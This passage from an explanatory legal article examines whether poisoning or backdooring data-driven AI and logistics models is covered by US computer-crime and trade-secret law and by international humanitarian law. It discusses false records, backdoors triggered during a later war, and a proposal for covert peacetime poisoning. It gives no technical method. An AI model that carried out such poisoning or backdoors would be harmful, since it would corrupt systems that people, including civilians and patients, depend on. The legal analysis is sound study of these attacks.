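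The gap may be smaller for ordinary records than for specially designed inputs. An intruder who breaks into a warehouse database and changes 250 pumps to 400 has impaired the integrity of data, which the existing definition covers. A supplier who lies in a quote hasn't broken into anything, but the government could use fraud law, which Mohr doesn't discuss.

A dishonest clerk is a harder case. Mohr expects that someone with permission to use a computer would exceed that permission by planting bad data. But he also cites *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them. A clerk whose job is to enter stock counts could type a false count without going into any off-limits part. Prosecutors might have more success with the ban on transmitting damaging information, because it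 doesn't depend on unauthorised access.

Mohr's argument about trade-secret law is less convincing. He suggests that a company could sue someone who poisoned or fooled its model, because the attacker would learn valuable secrets about how the model works. But an attacker can insert false records without learning any secret, and a weakness the attacker planted is hardly the company's trade secret. Mohr acknowledges that trade-secret law probably wouldn't cover copying a model from its outputs, since it permits reverse engineering, and that a company would struggle to collect damages from a foreign attacker.

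Mohr warns that the proposed amendment's phrase "impairment to output" could be so broad that investigators mistake an ordinary model error for a crime, or so vague that courts refuse to apply it to new kinds of attack. The requirement to prove intent or knowledge should protect a supplier who mistypes a date, though perhaps not from an expensive investigation. The AI-security sections of the fiscal 2026 defence act regulate the Pentagon's systems and purchases instead of redefining computer damage, as the amendment would.

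### Can a state lawfully poison another state's data?

International humanitarian law (the law of war) applies to data poisoning during an armed conflict much as it does to other cyber operations. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White argues that poisoning may count as an attack if the attacker could reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage, even if the harm is delayed or indirect. If it does, the attacker must distinguish military from civilian targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

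Many operations against military logistics might not meet that definition. Delaying delivery of a pump keeps a troop carrier in the workshop but doesn't damage it. Falsifying a hospital's records so that it runs out of insulin could foreseeably kill patients, so it is much easier to classify as an attack. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object" that humanitarian law protects. If it isn't, changing civilian records would count as an attack only because of its physical consequences.

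White is more concerned about poisoning before a war. If a state corrupts an adversary's training data in June and war begins the following January, humanitarian law doesn't apply at the time of the poisoning, and White argues that the later harm doesn't bring the poisoning under it. Human rights law might restrict some of these operations, but White considers it a poor fit for most poisoning of military systems abroad. The gap seems narrower for backdoors. If the attacker triggers one in January, that is a new act during the war, and humanitarian law would apply to it.

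Even in peacetime, states may not use force against each other or coercively intervene in each other's affairs, but they disagree about how these rules apply to computers. France maintains that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty even without force or coercion, while the United Kingdom has rejected a separate rule of that kind. According to Mohr, disagreements between US agencies have kept the US government from developing clear legal positions. He leaves open whether hacking a logistics model could be a use of force or a prohibited intervention. A government considering the covert peacetime poisoning that Conti proposes could exploit this uncertainty.

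White looks for an answer in the Martens Clause, a principle from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of humanity and public conscience where treaties contain no specific rule. He wants to challenge the orthodox view that the clause, as part of the law of war, has no force before a war starts. He would consider whether harm to civilians was foreseeable, how essential the affected system was, and whether anyone could reverse the damage.

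These considerations matter for civilian supply because armies, companies and aid agencies often share data. If a port used one database to schedule ammunition, food imports and humanitarian aid, a state that poisoned the database's arrival times could foreseeably delay all three. The false records might also spread to other models, where nobody could fully remove their effects. Poisoning a closed database of tank parts would pose much less danger to civilians. White acknowledges that the Martens Clause supplies no detailed rules and doesn't solve the problem of identifying or punishing an attacker. Two governments could accept his argument and still disagree about whether poisoning the port's database was lawful.
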